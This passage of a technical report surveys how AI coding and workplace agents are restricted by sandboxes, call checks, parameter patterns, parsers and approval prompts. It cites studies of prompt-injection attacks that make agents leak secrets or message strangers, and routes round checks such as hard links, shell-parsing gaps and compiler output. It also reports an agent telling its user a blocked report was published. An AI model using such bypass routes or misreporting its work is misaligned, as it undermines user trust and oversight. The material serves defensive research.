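The kernel has no information about the user's task. Joos and Pradel give the example of an agent that adds a line to a shell's startup file. This is reasonable if the user asked it to change where the shell looks for programs, but suspicious if the user asked for a better README. Both cases involve the same file and the same kind of access, so a Landlock rule has to allow both or neither.

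The kernel also cannot interpret an encrypted request to a remote service, such as a mail server. In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 harmful outcomes that occurred without it. The 28 it missed included harmful chat messages, unsafe text in files, and changes made inside another service, such as uploads or database edits.

Another difficulty is that Landlock restricts only the processes to which someone has applied it. A tool built into the harness runs with the harness's own rights unless the developer restricts the harness too, and a tool on another server runs under a different kernel. IronClaw, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, sandboxes the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through a Model Context Protocol server.

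Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four general-purpose assistants, with up to three attempts at each. Five of the attacks tested whether a sandbox protected secrets, settings and the agent's own code. Nanobot blocked all five with its sandbox on, and IronClaw and NemoClaw blocked four each. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none. But on all four agents, an attacker could extract another user's data and make the agent send messages to strangers. NemoClaw runs the entire agent inside a sandbox, but this does not separate people who share the agent from each other, and 11 of the 16 attacks succeeded against it.

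### Combining a call check with a sandbox

Since each kind of limit lacks information that the other has, using both seems sensible. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested what happens when they meet. They list the information available at each point:

| Action | Call check | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the call | The file that the path leads to |
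| Write a file | The path in the call | Whether the location allows writing |
| Send a web request | The service's name and the message | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and network it tries to use |

In the central example, a coding agent has to upload a status report to an approved service, and an injected instruction tells it to include a secret. The sandbox blocks all network access, including the upload of the legitimate report. The harness therefore uses a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends any request the call check approves. The call check examines only each request's destination, not its contents.

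Singh and Srinivasa did a pilot of 110 runs and a larger test of 300. They measured harm from the resulting files and messages instead of the defences' own logs. The table shows how many attack runs caused harm and in how many ordinary runs the agent completed its task.

| Defence | Pilot: harm | Pilot: tasks done | Larger test: harm | Larger test: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
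| Call check | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with mediator and secret filter | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator allowed those uploads again, but secrets also leaked again because they went to an approved destination. The secret filter blocked any message that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. It worked in the pilot, but in the larger test both runs of one task leaked a secret by sending only part of a line.

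These numbers don't isolate the kernel's contribution, because the harness also refused some calls before they reached the sandbox. A further study of 72 runs provides clearer evidence. When the agent wrote to a protected file through another name for it, the harness's path checks missed the write and the sandbox stopped it. The secret filter also missed encoded secrets in that study, as did the researchers' own detector in three runs. A stricter rule prevented the leaks by refusing all web requests and shell commands after the agent had read a sensitive file, but it also blocked legitimate reports.

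The same pattern appeared with two existing products, SafeAgents as the call check and OpenShell as the sandbox. Among 80 runs, OpenShell alone allowed no observed harm but blocked the legitimate uploads. Adding SafeAgents and a mediator restored the uploads but also let encoded secrets out in both runs of one attack. Twelve of the attack runs had no usable result because the model that judged calls for SafeAgents did not return a readable answer. A later replay suggested that the model had run out of space for its output.

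Singh and Srinivasa then had the mediator check the message as well as the destination. The first version accepted only a few exact texts. It stopped both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. Both times, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A second version converted the notations to a single form before comparing the texts, and in four more runs it delivered both legitimate reports and neither secret.

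These tests all used one locally run model and handwritten attacks, with two runs for each combination of task and defence, so the counts are too small to estimate how often such leaks would happen in practice. The tests do show that a mediator can reopen a channel that a sandbox has closed. The successful message check was also easy because the researchers knew the correct report in advance, whereas a summary that an agent writes in its own words has no fixed text to compare it with.

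## Does the pattern describe what will actually run?

Singh and Srinivasa's mediator refused two legitimate reports because of how a line break was written, although a person would have read the same words. Parameter patterns have the same weakness, which can also make them permit something harmful. The harness tests a string and then passes it to a file system, a database or a shell, which interprets it by its own rules. If the two interpretations differ, the harness approves one action and the receiving system carries out another.

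The gap between what a pattern describes and what actually runs is wide for some parameters and almost absent for others, and developers can often narrow it. People who favour limits in the operating system see this gap as the main reason not to rely on patterns.

### File names and the files they lead to

The analyst's rule accepts paths in `reports/` that end in `.csv`. Whoever creates or renames a file chooses its extension, so a file that ends in `.csv` may contain a table, a list of passwords or a program. The extension check works as long as everyone who adds files to the folder uses `.csv` only for tables, so it protects better against an agent's mistakes than against an attacker who can save files there. It restricts a tool that writes files even less, because another program may later run the contents whatever the file is called.

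The path alone doesn't determine which file the program will open either, because that also depends on the program's current folder and any symbolic links, as with the monitors that Garfinkel studied. Some file systems ignore capitalization, so a denylist that contains one spelling misses the others. A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, is more difficult to detect because neither name is the original, so following links doesn't reveal the other one.

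### Queries that begin with SELECT

A query that starts with SELECT can still change the database if it calls a function that does so. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories*, a volatile function can do anything, including change the database, and functions are volatile unless their developer labels them stable or immutable. Suppose the company has a volatile function that archives old orders. A SELECT query that calls it matches the analyst's pattern and moves the orders.

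A pattern can't check whether a query calls only functions labeled stable or immutable, which are supposed to leave the database unchanged. The labels don't appear in the query's text, and a query can use a view or an operator that calls a function without naming it. The labels also don't guarantee that the database stays unchanged. PostgreSQL requires stable and immutable functions written in SQL or a procedural language to contain no SQL command except SELECT, but its developers concede that this is not "a completely bulletproof test", because such a function can still call a volatile one that changes the database.

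A read-only transaction puts the check in the database. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that the database refuses in this mode, including INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands, even when a function issues them. Temporary tables stay writable, though, and the mode does not prevent all writes to disk. An administrator can make read-only the default for a session, but a command within the session can override that default for a single transaction. An agent that writes its own SQL could therefore turn the protection off unless something else blocks that command.

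Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a stricter mode for the PostgreSQL databases that Google hosts and suggests it for agents' tools, among other uses. An administrator can lock a session so that no command in it can restore write access. The database then also blocks functions that the customer wrote in a procedural language and functions with side effects outside ordinary transactions, such as ending another user's session. This can block harmless functions too, so administrators can make exceptions. Neither mode keeps the analyst from reading the payroll table, so the database grants described earlier are still needed.

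### Permitted programs with powerful options

A shell command passes through at least two interpreters. The shell divides the line into commands, replaces variables and wildcards with values, and starts the programs. Each program then interprets its own arguments. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) points out that a checker can divide a line exactly as the shell does and still approve something harmful. Some programs for inspecting or sorting text can also write to a file named in an argument, and others have options that start a second program. A rule that permits such a program by name permits all of these uses.

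A command's effect also depends on the files it reads. For example, a version-control program reads settings from the project folder, and those settings can name other programs to run. An attacker who controls the project's files can change what a command does without changing its text.

Li's definition of a violation reflects this. Let δ(s) be the checker's decision on a command s, and let Eff(s, σ) be the effects of running s when the files and environment are in state σ. A violation occurs when

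δ(s) = allow, and Eff(s, σ) includes an effect that the policy forbids

The decision depends only on the text s, but the effects also depend on σ. A pattern could therefore give the right answer in one folder and the wrong answer in another.

Some harnesses don't record a command's effects afterwards either. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of a shell tool that does not track which files a command touched. The description includes an instruction to run a version-control command if the model needs to know.

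### What a regular expression cannot describe

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) explains part of the problem mathematically. A language here is a set of strings, and a program that checks input must be at least as powerful as the language it checks. SQL allows bracketed queries to nest inside other queries to any depth, and the finite-state machine behind a regular expression in the strict sense can't track unlimited nesting.

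A machine with a finite number of states cannot check whether brackets nested to any depth are balanced. Suppose it has k states, and consider its state after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k opening brackets. That makes k + 1 counts but only k states, so two different counts, i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. If i closing brackets follow, the machine must give the same result in both cases. But only the string with i opening brackets is balanced, so one result is wrong.

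Sassaman and colleagues used this result to criticize tools that protected databases by approximating the permitted queries with a finite-state machine. The developers of one tool had accepted that their approximation was too permissive but argued that the problematic nested constructions did not occur in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four such constructions in PostgreSQL's grammar, including one that can place a data-changing statement in brackets before a SELECT. They didn't demonstrate an attack on the tools, which had performed well on standard tests. The developers' argument was about queries that ordinary applications assemble from fixed pieces. It is weaker for an agent, because a model can write any query the database accepts.

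The theorem doesn't rule out every pattern on queries. It applies to SQL as a whole, and a policy may need only a small part of it. This pattern describes its set of queries exactly:

```text
SELECT region, SUM\(amount\) FROM sales WHERE year = [0-9]{4} GROUP BY region
```

Only the year can vary. The analyst's actual pattern uses `SELECT\b[^;]*` to cover far more, so it accepts text without checking its structure. Some regular-expression dialects support recursion, which can match nested brackets, but a pattern that reproduced the whole SQL grammar would be very hard for a person to review.

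### When two parsers disagree

A parser is a program that works out the structure of a text. Using one avoids the problem with nesting, but the harness's parser and the database's parser may still disagree. Sassaman and colleagues describe the danger with a simple formula. A sender encodes a message M as E(M), and the recipient decodes it with D. The recipient has misunderstood if

D(E(M)) ≠ M

One example comes from the certificates that prove a website's identity. Certificate authorities and some browsers used different rules to decide where a name ended. As a result, an authority could sign a certificate for one site, and a browser would accept it as proof of another site's identity.

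SQL has many dialects, and several query checkers that Sassaman and colleagues reviewed used a different grammar from the database they protected. If the checker and the database use different character encodings, they may also read a quoted value as ending in different places. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars (which allow nesting), whether both describe the same language. An algorithm can decide this for the more restricted grammars that PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL use, but none of the reviewed projects had published a proof that its grammar matched the database's.

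A rule can change meaning even when it is translated faithfully from one operating system to another. Jing (2026) moved a set of rules for agents from Windows to Linux in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*. One rule protected a folder through an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up. Windows ignores capitalization in these names, but Linux doesn't, so the same spelling could refer to a different variable or to none. The translated rule looked correct but no longer protected the right folder.

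### Patterns that match too much

Other failures come from patterns that are wrong. MITRE, a US non-profit, catalogues common software weaknesses, and its entry *Regular Expression without Anchors* covers patterns that lack the `^` and `$` anchors described earlier. The mistake still occurs in mature software. CIRCL's *Regular Expression without Anchors* lists a vulnerability from May 2026 in Jupyter Server, which runs interactive programming notebooks. The server's check on where a web request came from anchored the pattern at the start of the value but not at the end.

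A related MITRE class covers permissive regular expressions, which accept more than their author intended. In MITRE's example, a program checks that a value is a numeric network address before passing it to a command. The command interprets some number formats differently from the checker, so an approved value can lead to a different address. Anchoring the pattern doesn't by itself prevent this mismatch.

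### The gap in current coding agents

Li compared the decisions of eight coding agents' unmodified command checkers with what Bash did when given the same commands. All eight checkers permitted some actions that a read-only policy forbade. Li wrote the policy and expressed it in each product's rules as closely as the product allowed, so a failure may reflect the limits of those rules rather than a parser bug.

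Human approval can fail in a similar way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, the security company Wiz found six assistants whose approval step could mislead the user about which file would change. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw, but Anthropic placed it outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* adds that current versions of Claude Code resolve symbolic links.

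### Resolving a path before checking it

For files, the remedy is to work out where the path leads and check that location:

1. The harness joins a relative path to the folder from which the tool will run.
2. It has the operating system follow any symbolic links and return the final location.
3. It compares that location with the permitted folder, one folder name at a time. Comparing only the opening characters could admit a neighbouring folder with a similar name.
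4. It opens the file, confirms that this is the file it checked, and gives the tool the open file instead of the path.

The last step addresses the timing problem that Garfinkel described. The harness should also resolve the path before it asks a user for approval. Wiz advised vendors to do this and to flag any write outside the project.

ShellPlan is a command checker that Li built in response to the ParseGap results. To open a file for writing, it starts at the project's top folder and goes down one folder at a time, rejecting symbolic links and confirming each folder's identity. Before it erases a file's old contents, it checks that the file has only one name, to rule out hard links. Li tested this with a program that kept replacing a folder with a link to another location. In 1,000 rounds, ShellPlan wrote nothing outside the project, but 741 rounds ended in an unhandled error.

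A file's location doesn't show what the file contains. A tool that expects a table can try to read the file as one and return an error if that fails. This tests the format better than checking the extension does, but a table of sensitive data, such as a list of salaries, would still pass.

### Replacing free text with narrow parameters

The gap mostly disappears if the model never writes a query. Instead of `run_query`, the company could give the analyst a tool called `sales_total` with two parameters:

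```json
{
  "group_by": { "enum": ["region", "product"] },
  "year": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 2015, "maximum": 2026 }
}
```

With both parameters required and no others allowed, this tool has 2 × 12 = 24 permitted calls, and a tester could try them all. The developer writes one query for each grouping:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE year = $1 GROUP BY region;
SELECT product, SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE year = $1 GROUP BY product;
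```

The tool uses `group_by` to choose a query and sends the year to the database separately, as the value for `$1`. The database parses the query without the value, so nothing the model puts in `year` can become part of the SQL. Column names can't be sent as values, so the tool chooses between two complete queries instead of inserting a column name. This design is less flexible, because an analyst with a new kind of question needs a developer to add a tool or an option.

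Jing applies a similar idea to commands. Its checker receives a typed action rather than interpreting shell text itself. The action contains the operation, its arguments, the locations that any paths lead to and the program's identity. An agent can supply the action directly, or a separate component can translate a command into one. When that component can't determine what a command does, the checker sends the command to a person or refuses it.

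In a single-author preprint, Jing tested the checker on 65 scripts, 57 of which the policy should have refused. Without the checker, 25 of those 57 had forbidden effects. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. In a stricter setting, the harness also blocked anything the checker flagged for human review. This stopped every harmless script, because the checker could not classify the comments and template text around the real commands. Removing that text before the check solved the problem.

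Typed parameters don't guarantee that the checker and the tool agree, either. In an earlier version of Jing's system, two components used the same field for different purposes, so the same request got opposite decisions depending on which component produced it. The checker and the tool need a shared definition of what each parameter means.

### Parsing a query instead of matching it

Some analysts do need to write their own queries. The harness can then parse each query and check its structure. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a system from 2005 that does this:

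1. A developer collects queries that the application should accept.
2. Dejector parses them with the database's grammar and records which grammar rules they use.
3. It removes all other rules, which leaves a smaller grammar.
4. It generates a parser from the smaller grammar and rejects any query that this parser cannot read.

If the developer supplies the sales query above, a query for another year still passes because it has the same structure. A version with another query nested inside it fails because the smaller grammar has no rule for that. Dejector uses PostgreSQL's own parsing code to avoid a mismatch between dialects. But it depends on a particular version of that code, so upgrading the database also requires upgrading the checker.

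Checking the structure of the analyst's queries is not enough, because a query on the payroll table can have the same structure as one on the product table. The harness would also have to check the table names. No parser can tell from a function's name whether the function changes data. The database has that information, so free-form queries still need grants.

The harness must also refuse anything it cannot parse. Jing found that when the component that translated commands failed to parse one, it returned an empty list of arguments. The checker found nothing to forbid and let the command through. Jing changed the component to report an error instead, so the command is now refused.

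### Running the plan that passed the check

A checker might parse a command correctly, then hand the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Li designed ShellPlan to remove the second reading. It works in four steps:

1. ShellPlan translates the command line into a plan, a tree of programs with their arguments. It supports only part of the Bash language and asks for approval if a line uses anything else.
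2. It checks each program against the policy. For 20 common utilities, it also checks the arguments against a list of acceptable options and a limit on the number of files. It inspects a project's version-control settings before running a version-control command.
3. It replaces variables and wildcards with their values and checks the arguments again, because the new values could include a forbidden option.
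4. It has the kernel start each program directly, with the arguments as separate strings. No shell ever receives the original line.

Li proves that every program ShellPlan starts directly is either part of the approved plan or one of a few fixed read-only checks. Li also proves a limit on which files the utilities can write, assuming they behave as their specifications describe. The specifications matter as much as the parsing, since an early prototype without them permitted 32 of 55 harmful commands that used only allowed programs. ShellPlan never loosens the operating-system sandbox when it approves a command.

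In tests on fixed commands, ShellPlan permitted none of 4,174 harmful ones. That number overstates the variety of the attacks, because about two-thirds came from a program that generated variations automatically. Li also tested ten models on 9 attack tasks and 10 ordinary tasks each:

| Check on commands | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
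| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 0 ms |
| An existing product's checker | 56 of 90 | 84 of 100 | 2.1 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.3 ms |

ShellPlan stopped every attack, but the agents completed 19 fewer ordinary tasks than they did without a check. Fifteen of those tasks deliberately asked for shell features ShellPlan doesn't support. It rejected the first attempt at all 40 tasks of this kind, and the agents found another way to complete 25. The stronger models adapted better: the six frontier models completed 56 of 60 ordinary tasks, while the four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without a check. Nobody was available to approve commands in these tests, so every request for approval became a refusal.

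In recordings of real coding work, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection and none of 108 in another. Every command in the second collection began by changing the current folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support yet. It also can't limit what a test suite does, because running one means running the project's own code. A policy may allow test suites to run, but then the proof about written files no longer applies.

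The evidence for ShellPlan comes from a preprint by Li, who designed the system, wrote the policies and ran the tests. But Li set the plan for the study of recorded work in advance and reported results unfavorable to ShellPlan, including a harmless command whose output differed from Bash's. Reviews of two earlier versions found a total of 14 security flaws. In a third review, the final version resisted all 21 harmful commands under the read-only rules, but its protection of version-control files still had a gap when agents could write to the project. Independent tests would show whether others can find more flaws.

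### Parameters that suit a pattern

Patterns work well when the receiving program treats a value as a single piece of data, but badly when it treats the value as instructions, because whoever writes the pattern then has to predict what another interpreter will do.

| Parameter | Does a pattern suit it? | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, such as an order number | Yes | A match on the whole value, with a fixed length and few permitted characters |
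| Enumeration, such as a region | Yes | A list of exact values |
| Email or network address | Usually | One standard form before the check, or exact values if there are only a few |
| File path | Only in part | The resolved location, with a pattern for naming rules |
| Database query | Only for a few fixed queries | Narrow tools, or a parser combined with database grants |
| Shell command | No | Narrow tools, or a checked plan that runs without a shell |
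| Program code | No | An operating-system sandbox |

Even a perfect parser would not be enough for program code, because it can recover the code's structure, but no algorithm can determine in advance what every possible program will do. A pattern on queries or commands can still catch ordinary mistakes with little effort, so a company may want to keep one as a first filter, but it should not be the payroll table's only protection from the agent.

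## Can the rules be kept up without blocking ordinary work?

Someone has to write each pattern, even one that describes its calls exactly, and update it when a folder moves or an analyst needs a new kind of query. People who favour fixed rules for each role expect this work to be modest because jobs change slowly. Those who favour rules for each task give the work to a language model, and those who favour enforcing limits through the operating system hope to need far fewer rules. They disagree about whether people can write rules that are complete enough to protect something and still loose enough to allow ordinary work.

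### One file, two readers

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes an attempt to enforce one short rule, that the compiler may read certain source files but the agent may not. Roy, who works at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. The agent edits the program, builds it, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. The restricted files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler must read them to build the program, but if the agent reads them, their contents enter a transcript that leaves the machine.

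Three mechanisms could refuse a read: the container, which sets the agent's user account and the folders it can reach; the permission rules, which match the text of a command or a path; and the sandbox, which restricts paths. None of them can allow or refuse a read based on which program is reading, and the agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under its own account. An instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session states the full rule but can't enforce it.

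Roy listed fifteen kinds of route by which a protected file could reach the agent and worked out which mechanisms would refuse each. The container stops none of them, because the files are in the project folder that the agent works on. The other two overlap very little:

| Refused by | Routes | What the routes involve |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Reading or re-encoding the file with a program that the rules name |
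| Sandbox alone | 7 | Shell commands whose text doesn't reveal the program or the path that the rules name |
| Permission rules alone | 1 | The agent's built-in tool for reading files |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler's other output modes, a build recipe, the version history, a hook, and a tool server |

All five uncovered routes use a program that the setup already permits. The compiler is the hardest case because it can print a source file using the same access that it needs for the build.

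This table is mostly one person's reasoning about one setup. It is based on 60 judgements, four for each route. The 30 about the container and the instruction file don't vary by route. Of the 30 about the permission rules and the sandbox, Roy read four from the rules, took five from Anthropic's documentation, and inferred the other 21. Roy tried only two routes, on dummy files, and the harness refused both. Nobody else checked the classification, and each row stands for a class of routes, so the counts don't indicate how often an attack would succeed.

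The negative results apply to a user without administrator rights. An administrator could have the kernel block the agent's processes from the protected files and let the compiler read them, but the agent could still run the compiler and read its output. Roy also considered a broker, a build service that runs under a second user account and holds the protected files. The agent would submit its code and receive a filtered reply. Error messages in the reply would reveal the source lines they quote, but with only "passed" or "failed", the agent couldn't correct its mistakes. A person would also have to maintain the build recipe. Roy kept the existing setup and accepted that some protected content could leak through the build's output.

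### From 14 rules to 586

Roy's permission rules were a denylist. The public record of changes to the denylist covers five weeks, and throughout that time the list protected the same two targets, a folder and a single file.

| Version | Rules | New command names | Command names in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | – | 10 |
| First revision | 488 | 118 | 128 |
| Second revision | 540 | 13 | 141 |
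| Third revision | 556 | 4 | 145 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 0 | 145 |

The shrinking number of new names shows only that Roy had stopped finding programs to add, not that the list was nearly complete. Adding more names would not close the route through the compiler, which has to stay allowed because the build needs it.

The last revision fixed an inconsistency between two lists of commands in the script that generated the rules. One list was for the folder and the other for the file, and nothing compared them. Fifteen commands were only on the folder's list, so the harness refused to run them on the folder but not on the file. Each rule covers one command and one target, so no single rule can require equal protection for both targets. Covering 145 commands on two targets takes at least 290 rules, and a third target would add at least 145 more. Few people could spot fifteen missing combinations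 by reading a list that long.

### Sixty-four refusals in seven weeks

Roy searched the transcripts of seven weeks of work for blocked commands to see how the rules affected daily work, and found 64. In 54 of them, the agent had joined several commands in one line and only one part broke a rule, but the harness blocked the whole line. A typical line would have deleted an old build folder, configured a new build and compiled it, but the rule against deletion blocked all three steps.

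Running only the permitted parts of a chained command could cause other problems, because later commands often depend on earlier ones. A better remedy is an error message that identifies the forbidden part, so that the agent can change it or ask for approval. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes a similar change at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's agents kept retrying commands that its sandbox had blocked. After Cursor changed the error message to show which limit had blocked the command, the agents recovered much better in internal tests, though the company gives no figure.

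Most of the refusals Roy reports were unrelated to the secret files. Limits on where the agent could work caused 28, and a rule against destructive commands caused 26. Five were deliberate tests, at least four involved a protected file, and one fitted no category. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files. The search couldn't find refusals by the built-in file tools, and Roy cautions that the counts can't be used to calculate a rate.

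### What an allowlist would change

These figures describe a denylist, which has to name every program that can read a file, and nobody can be sure it is complete. With an allowlist, an omission would block a legitimate command instead of exposing the file. Roy makes a similar contrast with type enforcement, a scheme from 1985 in which a finite table lists what each program may do to each kind of file. If an entry is missing, the system refuses the action, and an auditor can check the policy by reading the table.

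An allowlist would spare Roy from naming 145 commands, but it would have to include the compiler, the build tool and the version-control program, so an agent could still use them to get around the restrictions. The imaginary company's analyst is easier to restrict because the role has only two tools and no shell.

The price of an allowlist is false refusals. ShellPlan, for example, cost agents about a fifth of their ordinary tasks. These refusals can lead to exposure too, if users respond by adding very broad entries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a general interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. (The post doesn't make clear whether these two shares are of all users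 or only of those with rules.)

*Agent Sandboxing* reports that broad entries in Cursor's allowlist, including one for a search program that seemed harmless, also gave agents more permission than the company wanted. Cursor decided to build a sandbox instead of a much more detailed allowlist.

### Asking a person

The usual answer to false refusals is to have a person approve any call that the rules don't cover, which works only if that person reads the requests. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 63% required an approval or a warning before risky actions (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

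Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and the company's August 2026 post reported 97%. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands, and the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

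Wu and colleagues, working outside the companies that sell agents, found in a survey that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully checked the agent's code (61%) and those who did not (67%). It was higher among those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices than among those who had not. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits rather than observation.

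The wording of an approval prompt may matter as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Users could also write the rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

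| Who decided | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model first, then user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules, then user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that reached them. Their rules led to fewer prompts but didn't reliably save time, because writing them took time too. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others. After a statistical correction, only the difference from the first group remained reliable.

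Yan's first group refused a far larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks and people were very different, but Yan's prompts would have been easier to review carefully, because there were only 18 of them and each described the action in plain language.

### Fewer prompts

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts by letting the agent work freely within fixed limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in internal use of Claude Code. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Each company measured its own product, and neither explains its method. The figures aren't comparable because one counts prompts and the other counts interruptions, and neither measures how much harm the sandbox prevented.

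A sandbox also needs upkeep. Haugland notes that many ordinary build and test commands need unexpected privileges, so a simple sandbox would block them. Anthropic later called sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), automatic approval inside a sandbox limits the risk only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Systems that write rules for each task can also limit how often they ask for approval. Progent asks only when a policy update would expand the agent's permissions, which was true of about 6% of its updates on AgentDojo.

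Anthropic's classifier replaces most permission prompts with a model's judgement. In an early test it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. After a block, the agent could usually find another way to proceed. But the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. When a user turns the classifier on, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check. Narrower rules stay in force, so someone still has to maintain them.

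### Keeping the rules in one inventory

After the last revision, Roy began to generate all the rules from a single inventory of protected targets. The script can then apply every command to every target:

```text
for each protected target t:
    for each command c that can read files:
        write a rule that refuses c on t
```

This design rules out the mismatch between the two lists, but any command that nobody thought of will still be missing. Roy doesn't report how the new arrangement performed.

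The imaginary company could use an inventory for its allowlist too. One entry could list the reports folder and the `sales` and `products` tables as readable by analysts. A script could generate the path pattern, the sandbox rule and the database grants from that entry, so that one edit would update all three when the analysts' job changes.

### Learning from logs and approvals

A log of refused calls shows where the rules get in the way. In Roy's log, chained commands accounted for most refusals, which nobody could have learned from the rules alone. Few teams have such a record, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. A log of refusals also omits harmful calls that the policy permitted, so using it alone encourages people to loosen the rules.

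Software can also propose rules from a log of past access decisions. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) tested this in two settings, each with nine correct rules known in advance. When a language model and a second method both proposed candidates, the system recovered at least 89% of the correct rules in every run. At most 2.5% of its decisions on requests set aside for testing wrongly granted access. In one run, the system chose a rule broader than the correct one. Both fitted the log equally well because it contained no refused request that only the broader rule would have allowed. The analyst's rule could end up too broad in the same way if the log contained only queries on permitted tables.

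Rules learned from mistakes can also become too strict. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that writes new rules after a model classifies an episode as harmful. The model sometimes misclassified legitimate acts as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague, which could lead to needless restrictions. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

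*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which creates rules from the user's approvals as they happen. It is designed to replace the choice between allowing a tool once and allowing it always. If an agent tries to search a sales folder, for example, the user can permit searches in that folder only. ConLeash records where the data in each approved call comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does. It permits a later call without prompting the user if all four stay within a boundary the user has approved.

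On a benchmark built by its designers, ConLeash permitted 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the approved limits. In recordings of 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred it to ordinary prompts. ConLeash's weakness is that a careless approval also becomes a standing rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

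### Trial runs that only record

A company can also test a new rule on real traffic before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to do this on Amazon's agent platform. The system evaluates the new policy on every request and logs the result, without affecting whether the request goes ahead. Once an administrator trusts the results, they switch the policy on. Amazon recommends this to avoid unintended refusals but publishes no measurement of how many it prevents. In the analyst's case, a week of logging would probably have shown that the query pattern refuses WITH queries.

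A replay does something similar with old records. The best evidence comes from NOMOS, whose replay caught the telecom rule that would have refused almost every payment request. *VEPA* (2026) also uses replay when it revises an agent's rules, because a change that fixes a new failure can break something that already worked.

Both methods can miss problems that don't appear in the traffic they cover. A week of requests in June, for example, won't include the queries that analysts need only at the end of the year. Neither method shows how the agent would have adapted after a refusal, so a count of refused calls can overstate the lost work. A new rule also provides no protection while it only records calls, so the company needs to keep its older limits in force until the trial ends.

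## Can a rule on parameters tell what a call is for?

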